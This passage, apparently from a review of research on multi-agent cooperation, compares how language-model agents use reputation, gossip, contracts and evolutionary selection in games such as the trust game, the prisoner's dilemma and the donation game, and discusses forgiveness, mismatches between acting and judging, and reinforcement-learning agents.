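| Contracts with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

Reputation came last among the four kinds of support. More surprisingly, these models did worse with the fuller record than with the short one. Standing norms depend on the fuller record because a judge needs it to tell whether a past refusal was justified.

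The results behind these averages varied widely between games. On the same scale, the short record scored about 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.17 in the public goods game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma. The trust game is the closest to buying a service, because one player pays first and the other decides whether to share the returns. Reputation may therefore work better in ordinary trade than its overall ranking suggests.

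Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents may have struggled because they could not agree on a norm for interpreting one another's histories. Agents must work out what a history implies, whereas a contract states what each action will earn. In the reputation games, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions. Tewolde regards the ranking as a starting point because the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement.

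ALIGN's much higher cooperation rates probably have several causes. Its messages included a judgement, all the agents in a run used the same model, and cooperating brought a larger return. In the ALIGN donation game, being helped once in the next round was worth 4.95 times what an agent gave up by helping now, after discounting, compared with only 1.6 times in the CoopEval prisoner's dilemma.

### The missing test of forgiveness

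None of the games tested what happens when an agent cheats, reforms and tries to regain its partners' trust. The table covers the main experiments in each study.

| Study | False reports | Treatment of defectors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No test | Judges mostly disapproved of defection | Judges usually approved of a bad agent's contribution |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Two colluding liars | Agents helped a constant defector less over time | No test |
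| Ren and colleagues | No test | Agents cut links to those with low scores | No test |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No test | Models defected against recent defectors 80–100% of the time | No direct test |

The games were also too short to show the harm of never forgiving. The proofs behind ALIGN use permanent punishment, in which one reported defection ends all future help. But in 36 rounds, each of the nine agents acts as donor only about four times. If 5% of reports were wrong, about 81% of honest agents would never be falsely reported in those four turns, so permanent punishment could look harmless.

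CoopEval comes a little closer, because players saw only the last three rounds, so older defections expired. However, each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so only about 41% of games lasted long enough for a first-round defection to expire.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record from two to four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and found more cooperation with shorter records. They suggest that language models handle long histories badly, but faster forgiveness could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

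A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could have one agent cheat a set number of times and then behave well, and count how many good acts it needs before others help it again. A second agent could be given the same bad record in error. If partners took equally long to trust both, the system would allow agents to be forgiven but would not effectively correct mistaken records.

### Acting one way and judging another

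The experiments suggest that models may judge others by a different rule from the one they act on. In CoopEval, players usually defected against partners that had just defected. When Wei and colleagues used models as judges, those whose judgments were close to image scoring mostly disapproved of defecting, even against bad partners. A model that acted and judged in these ways would refuse the translation supplier and then lower the glossary seller's rating for doing the same. Peña and colleagues found that no norm with this kind of mismatch was both highly stable and highly cooperative.

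The evidence for the conflict is indirect. The two studies used different models, and the CoopEval players defected often in general, so some of those refusals may not have been punishment. ALIGN's agents both acted and judged, but the published tone results only compare donors that helped with donors that refused. They don't show whether agents criticised a refusal less when the recipient was a known defector, which is where standing and image scoring differ.

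Small changes in the set-up can also change behaviour greatly. Without a reputation system, GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* and 9% of the time in the one Ren and colleagues used. The two studies used different payoffs, prompts and personalities.

An operator also cannot rely on broad labels such as "reasoning model". The reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* never helped without gossip. But in *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time without reputation information, compared with 20% for models trained mainly to follow instructions. The reasoning models in *SODE* also distinguished more sharply between partners with high and low scores.

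Models may do well in these games partly because their training data includes discussions of them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this happened with the prisoner's dilemma, where their models did best. ALIGN's prompts also explained that public messages could affect how others later treated an agent, and told the agent to consider whether deviating would raise its total payoff. This is close to giving the agent the theory and asking it to apply it, whereas a purchasing agent told only to buy a cheap translation by morning would have no such guidance.

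### Agents that adapt or learn

The behaviour of one generation of models may not last if owners keep replacing agents that earn less. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), new agents in a donation game could learn from the strategies of successful predecessors. Populations running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than those running GPT-4o. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that the agents had central access to one another's past acts, and that the game had a fixed end, so purely self-interested agents had no reason to cooperate.

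Tewolde and colleagues simulated a market in which models that earned more became more common. Repeated play, mediation and contracts all reached scores of at least 0.99, because selection removed the models that used them badly. With no such mechanism, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The method couldn't be applied to reputation, where every player's result depends on a changing mix of partners, so the study doesn't show whether selection would improve its score too.

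Unlike language models, reinforcement-learning agents start without knowing what a label means and adjust their behaviour by trial and error. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) found in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that such agents must agree on how to assign labels and, at the same time, on how to respond to them. Agents using a standard learning method often settled on uncooperative behaviour.

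A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a share *x* of donors discriminate by label and the rest never help. If everyone shares the same labels under simple standing, a good label brings only *xb* in help, so helping a good partner pays if

*x*(1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.05, *x* has to exceed about 37% before discriminating yields a higher payoff than defecting and can spread without further encouragement. Below that level, a learner that tries helping lowers its payoff and goes back to defecting.

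Anastassacos and colleagues improved the results by rewarding learners for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves, and by adding some agents with a fixed cooperative strategy. A marketplace could add similar agents by shipping default software that discriminates by label, though in this example more than a third of donors would have to use it.

Language models can sometimes skip this stage. In the ALIGN donation game, agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode helped in every round, including the first, when nobody had a reputation yet. They could work out from the game's description that a good reputation would benefit them.
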